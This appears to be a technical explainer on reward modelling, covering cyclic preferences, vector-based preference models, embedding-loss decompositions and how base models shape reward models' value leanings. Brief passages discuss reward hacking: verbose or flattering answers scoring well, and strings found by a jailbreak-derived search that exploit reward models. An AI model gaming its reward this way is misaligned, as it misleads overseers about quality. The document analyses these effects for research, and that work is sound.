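Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each annotator is consistent, but the pooled preferences are cyclic, or intransitive. The Marquis de Condorcet described such preferences in the 1780s as a problem for majority voting.

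### Why no reward fits the cycle

A probability of 2/3 means odds of two to one, so the log-odds are ln 2, or about 0.69. To reproduce all three probabilities, a Bradley–Terry reward would need

r_A − r_B = ln 2, r_B − r_C = ln 2 and r_C − r_A = ln 2.

The left-hand sides add up to zero whatever the rewards are, but the right-hand sides add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. A larger model or better training can't help, because this holds for any three rewards.

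The loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is then 0.693 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), compared with 0.637 for a model that knew the true probabilities. The excess is

(2/3) ln(4/3) + (1/3) ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats per comparison.

A three-way tie is defensible because each answer is the first choice of one group. But answers that nobody can tell apart would also tie, so a developer who sees only the scores can't know whether people disagree or see no difference.

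### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's group is hidden context here, and so is a difference in instructions if some annotators were told to look for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Their best-known result is that Bradley–Terry training on pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Dong, Yu and Poupart also cite this result in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

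If every pair is compared equally often and the model is free to choose each reward, the derivative of the loss with respect to r_A is zero at the minimum, so A's predicted wins, summed over its opponents, equal its actual wins. The same holds for every other response. A response's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the rewards must rank the responses by average win rate. In the cycle, every answer wins half its comparisons, so all the answers get the same reward.

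The Borda order can contradict the majority. This can happen without group 3, when group 1 makes up 60% of the annotators and group 2 the other 40%.

| Comparison | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

There is no cycle now, and a majority prefers A to each of the alternatives. The model still gives B the highest reward, because B's average win rate is 70% and A's is 60%. B's average is higher because it beats C, which nobody in this population ranks first, by a wide margin. If the dataset had contained only A and B, A would have received the higher reward. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the data.

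Some people would call B the better compromise, since it is nobody's last choice and 40% of annotators like A least. The problem is that the developer never chose this rule. It follows from the loss function and the mix of responses that annotators compared.

Distributional preference learning predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, and a wide distribution can indicate hidden context. In the original cycle, one group ranks each answer first, another ranks it second, and the third ranks it last. All three answers would therefore get the same distribution, and independent draws from it would again predict 50% for each pair. The distributions would usefully show that people disagree about the answers, but not that the preferences form a cycle.

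Independent draws can produce cycles if the distributions have different shapes. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of the Efron dice, four dice with the faces

The four sets of values are (4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0), (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3), (6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1).

Four dice can be numbered so that each beats the next with probability 2/3 and the last beats the first. A single annotator whose impressions of four responses varied like rolls of these dice would produce cyclic preferences, so cycles don't require disagreement between people.

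### Comparing vectors instead of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single reward with a vector. Their General Preference Model computes it from the final hidden state, as a score head would. In the simplest version each response i gets two numbers, v_i = (a_i, b_i), scaled so that the vector has length one. The score for i against j is

s(i, j) = λ(a_i b_j − b_i a_j),

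and the probability that i beats j is σ(s(i, j)). Swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always add up to one. This property is called antisymmetry. The expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second, which means that a response beats those up to 180 degrees ahead of it and loses to those behind.

We can place the three bread answers 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.866) and C at (−0.5, −0.866). Each step from A to B, B to C and C to A is a turn of 120 degrees, whose sine is 0.866. With λ = 0.80, all three scores are 0.693, which is ln 2, so each probability is 2/3. Two numbers per response are therefore enough to represent the cycle that no set of rewards could fit.

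The full model has k such planes and adds up their scores, weighting each by its own λ, which depends on the prompt. With enough planes, it can match any table of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If the vectors may have any length, the Bradley–Terry model is a special case, since the vectors (r_i, 1) and (r_j, 1) give the score r_i − r_j. Models that read both responses together can also represent cycles, but they need a separate pass for each pair. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 passes with such a model and 16 with the General Preference Model.

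Representing cycles means giving up a property that makes training easier. When each response has its own free reward, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave, so training can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the best one. Makhijani and Ugander proved that no model of pairwise choice can have a concave log-likelihood in the responses' parameters and also represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Averaging the inputs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) puts the same mean vector in both positions. If the log-likelihood were concave, the first position would have to win with probability at least 2/3, but a response can beat itself only half the time. Losing concavity matters little for reward models that train every layer, because their loss isn't convex anyway. It matters more for a small head trained on stored embeddings.

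A policy can't simply maximise these scores, because a cycle has no best response. Zhang and colleagues instead average each response's score against the responses the policy currently produces. If the policy produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C has an average score of 0.7 ln 2, or about +0.49, because it beats the common answer A. B has −0.49 and A has zero. Training makes C more common, and B's score then starts to rise. The policy is in balance when it produces each answer a third of the time, and no other policy beats it on average. Equal scalar rewards would not have moved the policy away from producing A 80% of the time.

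The vectors reproduce the vote shares but don't show who cast which vote. Under the balanced policy, a user from group 1 gets A only a third of the time. To do better, the model would need information about the user.

### Do the gains come from cycles?

Zhang and colleagues had to build cyclic data to test their model. They used UltraFeedback, which rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of responses that form a cycle if the criterion changes from one comparison to the next, and labelled the pairs accordingly. The resulting four datasets had 216 to 363 examples each. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with the new head reached 100% accuracy on all four, while Bradley–Terry versions scored between 50.0% and 62.9%.

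The abstract compares the Bradley–Terry model to a random guess, but three of that model's four scores are about 62%. This is close to the ceiling of 67%, because a scalar reward can order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly. The embedding model's perfect scores came after 50 training passes over a few hundred examples and were measured on the same datasets. They confirm that the model can store cycles but give little evidence about whether it can predict new ones.

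On RewardBench, the General Preference Model also beat Bradley–Terry, by as much as 7.4 points with Gemma 2B and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But each RewardBench pair has one designated right answer, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can represent cycles. Much of the Gemma gain disappeared when another team, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. They trained the same base models on data from the same Skywork collection, with the same learning rate and number of passes.

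| Base model and team | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model, one plane | Hybrid, one plane plus a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.9 | 80.3 | – |
| Gemma 2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.6 | 91.4 | – |
| Llama 8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 |

With Gemma, the vector model's score barely changed, but the Bradley–Terry baseline rose by almost five points, so the advantage of one plane over a scalar reward shrank from 5.5 points to 1.2. The first baseline was probably undertrained or came from an unlucky run.

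The hybrid in the last column comes from Huang and colleagues, who noticed a geometric problem with the vector model. Add a fourth answer, D, that everyone prefers to A, B and C. The vectors of A, B and C sum to zero, so D's scores against them must also sum to zero, and if D beats two of them it has to lose to the third. A second plane solves this example, but a more tangled set of preferences can use up any fixed number of planes. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward to the score:

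s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + λ(a_i b_j − b_i a_j).

D gets a high reward. The first part is called transitive because it always yields a consistent ranking, and the second is meant to be purely cyclic. The 2016 Blade-Chest model, as Makhijani and Ugander describe it, already combined an antisymmetric product of vectors with a scalar strength for each competitor.

Any table of pairwise scores splits into these two parts in exactly one way. The transitive part of a response is its average score against all the responses, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. In the bread example, every average is zero, so the entire table is cyclic. In the trained hybrid, the plane meant for the cyclic part also affects the ranking unless the response vectors average to zero. In a trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the plane was helping to rank responses.

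In tests on UltraFeedback responses arranged as a cycle plus a dominant answer, models learned in two stages. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the score for ranking the dominant answer correctly and choosing at random within the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a two-plane vector model. A one-plane vector model never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

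On the harder RewardBench 2, the best hybrid beat the best alternative by 1.2 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead in the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct. Scores in that category come in steps of 0.98 points, which implies about 102 questions, so the lead over the best alternative is one question for each base model. Removing parts of the design sometimes raised the score; for example, the two-plane Llama hybrid improved from 70.7 to 71.3 without the rule that vectors must have length one.

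Policy training gives another hint about where the benefit comes from. Huang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy in three rounds and varied the weights of the two parts, using

(1 + c/√t) · transitive part + (1 − c/√t) · cyclic part

in round t. With the preference model based on Llama, the setting c = 1 worked best and reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Equal weights gave 40.6%, and c = −1, which emphasises the cyclic part, gave 38.7%. At c = 1, the weight of the cyclic part is zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The best policy thus came from a schedule that used the cyclic part sparingly. Differences this small could be noise, but they don't suggest that cycles were an important signal.

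Zhang and colleagues' policies won more often against GPT-4 Turbo when trained with the vector model, but they also wrote longer answers. After three rounds, their length-controlled win rate was lower than with a Bradley–Terry reward in all four comparisons.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results from the same kind of vector model, using three planes and training the policy with GRPO. They calculated each response's advantage in every plane separately and rescaled the advantages to the same spread before combining them. They also reduced the weight of any plane that started to dominate. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a scalar reward, and its answers were shorter. The rescaling and reweighting could explain most of this improvement, because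 they stop the policy from raising its score along only one dimension. That would be valuable even if nobody's preferences were cyclic.

### How common are cycles in real data?

None of these experiments measures how often real preferences about text are cyclic. The researchers created the cycles in both sets of UltraFeedback experiments by switching criteria between pairs. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological studies, such as Amos Tversky's from 1969, in which individuals made intransitive choices. But those studies don't show whether cycles matter for chatbot answers, where differences in quality may be large enough to outweigh them.

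Ordinary preference datasets are poorly suited to detecting cycles. A dataset with only one pair per prompt can't contain a cycle for any prompt. Rankings like those of InstructGPT's contractors rule out cycles within one person's judgements, because a ranking is transitive by definition. Finding cycles in a population requires several people to judge all three pairs among the same three responses.

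Noise can also make votes form a cycle when the underlying preferences don't. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one random vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time. If the responses are clearly ordered, with Bradley–Terry probabilities of 75% for neighbours and 90% for the top against the bottom, single votes still form a cycle 11% of the time. In the bread example, where the underlying preferences do form a cycle, the figure is 33%.

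A researcher could test for real cycles by collecting one independent vote on each pair in many triples. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these votes would form cycles in at most 25% of triples on average, and would reach that limit only if all three responses in each triple were tied. A higher rate would be evidence of real cycles. About a hundred triples would be enough if they were all as cyclic as the bread example. If only one in ten were, the ordered triples would pull the average well below 25%, and the researcher would need many votes on each pair to find the cyclic ones.

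Theory can't settle the matter either, because how often majority cycles occur depends on how people rank the responses. If every annotator ranked three responses at random, about 9% of large populations would have a majority cycle, and with many responses a cycle somewhere would be almost certain. People don't rank at random, though, and the more they agree that some responses are better than others, the rarer cycles become.

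### What the embedding hides

A reward model can only react to disagreements about differences that its embedding registers. Dong and colleagues turn this observation into a decomposition of the loss. For a pair of responses, let p be the true share of people who prefer the first, and let f be the share that the reward model predicts. Let q be the average of p over all pairs that look the same in the embedding. The excess loss is then exactly

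average of KL(p‖q) + average of KL(q‖f),

where KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The first term is the embedding loss, the cost of treating different responses as identical. The second is the agreement cost, which is what remains because no set of rewards reproduces the averages q, or because training hasn't found the best rewards. The split is exact because f, like q, has to be the same for all pairs that the embedding can't tell apart.

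Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 2/3 cycle. Give A the features (1, 0), B the features (0, 1) and C the features (1, 1), and let a coarse embedding contain only the first feature. A and C then have the same embedding. One beats B two-thirds of the time and the other only one-third, so their average against B is 50%. The average between A and C is also 50%, because the model can't distinguish them. Equal rewards fit these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero. The full embedding distinguishes all three responses, so q equals p and the embedding loss is zero, but no set of rewards fits the cycle that it preserves.

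| Embedding | Embedding loss | Lowest agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The figures here are in nats per distinct pair. The paper's figures are a third smaller because it also counts draws in which a response is compared with itself. The richer embedding moves the loss from one column to the other but leaves the total unchanged, because the best reward model predicts 50% for every pair in both cases.

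The decomposition helps developers decide what to change. If the embedding loss is large, a better base model could help. If most of the loss comes from using one score for people who disagree, even after careful training, a better embedding won't remove that part. The developer then needs something other than a single score, such as separate rewards for different groups or a model that can represent cyclic preferences. In the example, using both features and the vectors from earlier reduces the loss to zero.

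But a positive agreement cost doesn't prove there are cycles. The population with a 60% majority for A has none, and the Bradley–Terry predictions were still wrong for all three pairs.

### Can a richer embedding make the reward worse?

Dong and colleagues go further and argue that the two terms can move in opposite directions as the embedding gets richer, so an embedding of intermediate size may be best. Their theory assumes that the embeddings are nested, meaning that responses with the same richer embedding also have the same coarser one. Under that assumption, a richer embedding can only lower the embedding loss, but it can raise the agreement cost by exposing more of the disagreement to the model.

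But the total can't rise if the reward model reaches the lowest attainable loss over the whole population, because a model with the richer embedding can still give every response the reward it had before. With a linear score head, this means setting the weights of the new features to zero. Any increase in agreement cost is therefore at least matched by a fall in embedding loss.

The paper's theorems don't contradict this, because they give lower bounds on the loss. Combining them yields a floor of the form

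constant − m · e,

where e is the average of (p − q)² and m is at least 22 however one sets the free parameter in the proof. As the embedding gets richer, e falls and the floor rises. This holds all the way from the coarsest embedding to the richest, so the floor doesn't single out an intermediate size. The actual loss lies somewhere above it and can fall while the floor rises. A version for DPO has an arithmetical slip as well. It puts the embedding loss at 8e or more, where the proof supports only 2e. In the coarse embedding of the example, e is 1/36, so 8e would be 0.22, nearly four times the actual loss.

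A richer embedding doesn't have to raise the agreement cost, either. Suppose everyone has the same tastes and four responses have true rewards of 4, 0, 2 and 1. If an embedding merges the first two, the merged response beats the third 50% of the time and the fourth 61% of the time, while the third beats the fourth 73% of the time. No set of rewards fits all three probabilities. Separating the merged responses reduces the agreement cost to zero.

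One assumption in the paper can make a richer embedding increase the loss. The lower bounds cover only rewards that never predict a stronger preference than q for any pair. This condition can be very restrictive, although Dong and colleagues call it mild. Suppose 50% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. If the embedding merges A and B, the best reward predicts 75% for both against C, and the average excess loss is 0.042 nats. If the embedding separates them, the condition forces A and B to have equal rewards, because people are evenly split between them. Their predictions against C must then be equal too, so neither can exceed 60%, and the loss rises to 0.075. Without the condition, which ordinary reward models don't impose, the richer embedding lowers the loss to 0.031.

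### What the experiments measured

The restriction doesn't explain the experimental results, because the description of the fitting procedure doesn't include it. Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic data and three real datasets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, and the team compared each person's ratings to get preferences. Sushi contains many people's rankings of types of sushi, which the team used to calculate the share of people who prefer one type to another. MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot conversations. One person's ratings or rankings can't form a cycle, so any cycle in Jester or Sushi must come from pooling different people's preferences.

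The team embedded the jokes, sushi types and responses with two small sentence encoders, of about 22 and 110 million parameters, and did not train a language model as a reward model. For each embedding size, they grouped responses with identical codes and fitted one score per group. On the synthetic data, the codes were binary digits, and a larger embedding kept more of them. Grouping requires such coarse codes because ordinary embeddings are almost never identical. Even a single real number can distinguish any number of responses, so a language model's hidden states have practically no embedding loss in the paper's sense, whatever their dimension.

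As the embeddings grew, the embedding loss fell, the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. If each larger embedding contains the smaller ones and the same data are used for fitting and evaluation, the total for the best possible fit can't rise as the embeddings grow. Dong and colleagues don't explain why it did, but there are some clues in the appendix.

The team fitted the group scores for the explicit rewards by gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.05 and steps that shrank over time. The problem is convex, so gradient descent would reach the optimum if it ran long enough. With more groups, each score depends on fewer comparisons and may move more slowly, so training could stop before the scores reach their best values. The team also fitted the scores to a table of averages between groups. If every entry counted equally, a group with one joke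 had as much influence as a group with fifty, and the fit didn't minimise the loss that the team reported. Either problem could create a minimum at intermediate sizes. Running the fit to convergence, with groups weighted by size, would show whether the minimum remains.

The cause is clearer for DPO. The team took one fixed policy, calculated its implicit rewards and averaged them within each group, rather than training a new policy for each embedding size. If those rewards are partly wrong, averaging can hide the errors, and a finer grouping brings them back. A single group makes all the rewards equal, while one group per response leaves the policy's rewards unchanged, errors included. A minimum in between is unsurprising, but it doesn't mean that DPO would do worse with a richer embedding.

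Dong and colleagues separately study repeated training, where each round fits a reward and then makes high-reward responses more common in the data. They prove that this process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, and in ten rounds on synthetic data the total excess loss increased. Their procedure has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it keeps shifting the data as long as any two responses have different rewards. The result doesn't apply to a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset, even if training updates the embedding along with the score head.

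Richer embeddings can do harm when labels are scarce. Suppose each pair in the bread cycle gets a single vote. With the full embedding, the votes form a consistent ranking two-thirds of the time. The reward model can fit those votes perfectly, and with enough training it assigns near-certain probabilities to a ranking that doesn't exist in the population. With the coarse embedding, which merges A and C, this happens only when the two votes involving B both favour it or both go against it, which is 44% of the time. This is ordinary overfitting, and more votes or regularisation would reduce it in either case. To find out whether overfitting outweighs the benefits of a richer embedding, researchers would have to fit rewards on some people's votes and measure the loss on other people's.

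## How much does the choice of base model shape the reward?

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs, with the same loss and settings, can still give different rewards because they started from different base models. Training moves the score head only in directions in which the training pairs differ, so the base model's embeddings strongly influence the scores for anything the pairs don't cover. Few preference pairs compare love with freedom, for example. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether open reward models favour love or freedom, and found that it depends partly on whether the base model is Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

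### Scoring every token

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the method, which they call exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They paired the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" with each token in the reward model's vocabulary as a complete response, then sorted the tokens by reward. This requires scoring about 128,000 responses for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. Because the search covers every token rather than a sample, the top token is the model's highest-scoring one-token response to that prompt.

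One study searched ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model, with 2 billion parameters, gave its highest reward to "LOVE", and the Llama-based model, with 3 billion, gave its highest to "freedom".

The Llama-based model scored "freedom" only slightly higher than "LOVE", at 3.36 versus 3.25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap predicts that 53% of people would prefer "freedom" to "LOVE". Lower-case "love" scored only 2.28, so capitalizing it raised the score almost as much as replacing it with "freedom".

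The 2025 paper also measured how well the ten models' full rankings agreed with each other. Whether two models shared a base explained about 27% of the variation in agreement, in a regression with no other factors. When Christian and colleagues added the developer, the number of parameters and the position on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model's contribution was no longer significant at the 5% level. A stepwise regression kept the base model, but with a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for leaderboard position. The effects of base model, size and leaderboard position are hard to separate with these ten models, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and hold the three highest leaderboard positions in the group, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion.

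### Agency and communion

To infer values from token rankings, Christian and colleagues used a word list from psychology in their 2026 paper. Experts had sorted the words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Christian and colleagues scored 263 of these words with ten reward models, using 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best.

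The negative questions are a useful control because reward models overvalue common tokens, as the 2025 search showed. A model that simply gave familiar words more reward would rank the same words highly whether it was asked for the best thing or the worst thing. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing, so familiarity alone doesn't explain them.

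The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings follow bell curves, a random draw from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. On average, the ten best tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

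A second word list, based on moral foundations theory, gave less clear results. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the ranking for care clearly reversed when the question became negative. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher for both positive and negative questions, which looks more like a difference in how the models treat certain words than a difference in values.

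The reported p-values, several of them below 0.001, probably overstate the certainty. Four Gemma labels and six Llama labels can be assigned to ten models in only 210 ways, so a test that shuffled labels between whole models couldn't produce a p-value below about 0.005. The tests must have counted prompts or words as separate observations, and the 54 prompts are all much the same question. Better evidence comes from the base models and from controlled training.

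### From the reward model back to the base model

Christian and colleagues next measured how likely language models were to give each word as their own answer. They compared Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The same pattern, including the reversal for negative questions, appeared in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions, so the lean existed before instruction tuning.

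They also compared the two models without a word list, using DPO's implicit reward, which is the log-ratio of two models' probabilities. The formula doesn't require one model to have been fine-tuned from the other, so one can treat Llama as a fine-tuned Gemma and calculate the reward that would have produced it.

The raw log-ratio has a practical problem. Suppose Gemma gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The log-ratio is ln 1000, or 6.9, although neither model would ever produce the token. The paper therefore weights the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for Gemma's probability and q for Llama's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

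½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The junk token's score is now nearly zero. A word with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 40% under Llama scores 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35, where 0.25 is the average of the two probabilities and 4 is their ratio. Swapping the models flips the sign of every score.

As a check, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". On questions not used in the training, the ten words with the highest scores were those ten. The test was easy because the fine-tuned model always answered with one of them, but some of the alternative formulas failed it.

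The method gives these scores for the "greatest thing" question when applied to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and three sizes of Gemma 2. A positive score means the word is more typical of Llama.

| Llama 3.2 3B compared with | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.50 | −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.83 | −0.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +1.29 | −0.64 |

"Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 shared tokens in all three comparisons. "Love" scored lowest in two of them and second lowest, above a formatting mark, in the third. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model.

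After weighting, though, the score measures how visibly the two models' answers differ, not the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. It grows when a model concentrates its probability on one word. Larger models may do this more, which could explain why the gap between the two words widened with size. A strongly negative score for "Love" also doesn't mean that Llama rarely uses the word. If Gemma 2 27B is almost certain to begin with "Love", a score of −0.64 implies that Llama does so about 40% of the time. The tokens more typical of Llama also include "Friend" and "Har", presumably the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", which are communion words.

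It is still unclear how the base model's bias gets into the reward. An explicit reward model doesn't use the base model's word probabilities, so a word with a high probability needn't get a high reward. Perhaps the base model gives apt answers similar embeddings, and training on good chat responses then teaches the reward model to favor any answer with that kind of embedding. The paper doesn't test this and leaves the mechanism to future work.

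### Does more preference data remove the difference?

The ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both for two passes over the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley–Terry loss and settings.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, then stopped narrowing even though training continued for more than 5,000 more. The Gemma-based model came to reward agency words such as "choice" more and "neighbors" and "volunteers" less, while the Llama-based model came to reward "families" and "marriages" more and "accuracy" less.

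The team then varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The source of the pairs made little difference, but it took about 100,000 of them to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. But Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B produced a reward model with an even stronger lean towards communion than Gemma's. Its gap from Llama didn't narrow at all during training on the Skywork pairs, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

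The love-and-freedom pair of public models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. However, their developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, by keeping its language head and regularising the hidden states. This method may well preserve the base model's leanings too.

These runs are the best evidence that the base model causes the difference, but the 100,000 figure is rough. It is based on a single question and one model for each combination of base model and data. More pairs also meant more training, from about 1,600 steps to about 13,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training. The runs also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones frozen. Updating every layer might erase more of the base model's influence,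 or do it with less data.

The preference pairs may also contain little information about values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF usually take similar stances on contested topics and differ mostly in things like tone and verbosity. A few thousand pairs that set agency against communion might shift a reward model's values more than 100,000 ordinary pairs.

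### From single words to full responses

Reward models learn from paragraphs, so a one-word answer is an odd thing for them to score. In the token search, for example, the Llama-based model from the love-and-freedom pair ranked mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom. A model's preference between two bare words may also be a poor guide to how it scores a page of advice on whether to leave a job to be near one's parents, where both values are at stake and most of the reward depends on whether the advice is good.

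The 2025 paper also searched for high-scoring responses several tokens long and found similar patterns. It used greedy coordinate gradient, a technique from jailbreak research. But this kind of search finds strings that exploit the reward model, and these may not resemble anything a policy would write.

For ordinary full responses, the evidence concerns accuracy rather than values. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using the same data and tuning the learning rate for each. Replacing Llama with the best base of similar size raised the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%. The stage of training mattered about as much as the family. A reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one built on a version with supervised fine-tuning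 (training to imitate example responses) scored 84.2. In some subjects, the choice of base model can outweigh size. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged maths better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

Even the random seed used in pretraining can affect a reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared T5 reward models that differed only in their seeds. It found that a group with different pretraining seeds was more diverse than a group with different fine-tuning seeds, though many of the same reward hacks still worked on its members. Some differences between two base models may therefore be due to chance in a particular pretraining run. The love-and-freedom split is unlikely to be, since it recurs across so many sizes and versions of Llama and Gemma.

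### Do the leanings reach the policy?

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the closest independent evidence on trained policies. They gave language models short scenarios, such as a friend asking about a bad cake, and fitted a psychological model of politeness to the replies. The politeness model estimates how much weight a speaker gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B policies on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO. The estimated weight on being informative was higher for Qwen than for Llama in every combination of dataset and training method. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the estimates for the two base models never converged.

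All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3, so this is not a replication. The differences between the Qwen and Llama policies came from the policies' own starting points, not from differences between reward models. On one measure, how informative the speaker wants to seem, PPO brought all the policies to about the same value, while DPO left Qwen well above Llama. The shared reward model may have caused this convergence, though the two algorithms differ in other ways too.

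In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) also trace cognitive biases in language models mainly to pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues show that fine-tuning can matter a great deal too. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on different instruction data and measured their stances on topics such as immigration. Training Llama 3B on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on the synthetic dataset Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points.

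Preference training afterwards changed these stances much less. To test whether the data or the algorithm was responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting response was marked as chosen, DPO raised Llama 3B's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO left it unchanged, and reversing the labels lowered it by only 2 points. They attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. A reward model that favors one position could therefore have almost no effect on a policy trained with a strong penalty but a considerable effect on one trained with a weak penalty.

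A direct test would train the same starting policy twice, with two reward models that differ only in their base, and then look for agency and communion in its full answers. The result would matter to developers, who already have to choose whether the reward model and the policy should share a base. PPO works best when they do, and in tests by Malik and colleagues even two different fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B were a poor match. But a policy and a reward model with the same base may also share its leanings, and the formula for the best policy multiplies them together. If the starting policy produces "love" three times as often as "freedom", and the reward gap times β is 1 in favour of "love", the ratio rises to about eight to one. If the reward model favours "freedom" by the same amount instead, the ratio falls to about 1.1 to one.

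## What do preference data teach besides quality?

A reward model also picks up biases from the preference pairs themselves. Each label records which response the annotator preferred, but not which differences between the two led to that choice. The responses may differ in their facts, but also in length, use of bullet points, friendliness and the verbal habits of the models that wrote them. The reward model can use any of these differences to lower its training loss.

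Formatting can be part of what makes an answer good for the person reading it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) quotes an annotator who chose one plan for a cycling trip because "the list format helps me better read and understand" the route. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups formatting with verbosity, inflated politeness and flattery as surface traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal link to success, and that category is too broad.

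### Why do longer answers win?

Length can be something people value, something that merely goes with quality, or an artefact of how the data came about.

| Role of length | Why the longer answer about stale bread won | What a test would find |
|---|---|---|
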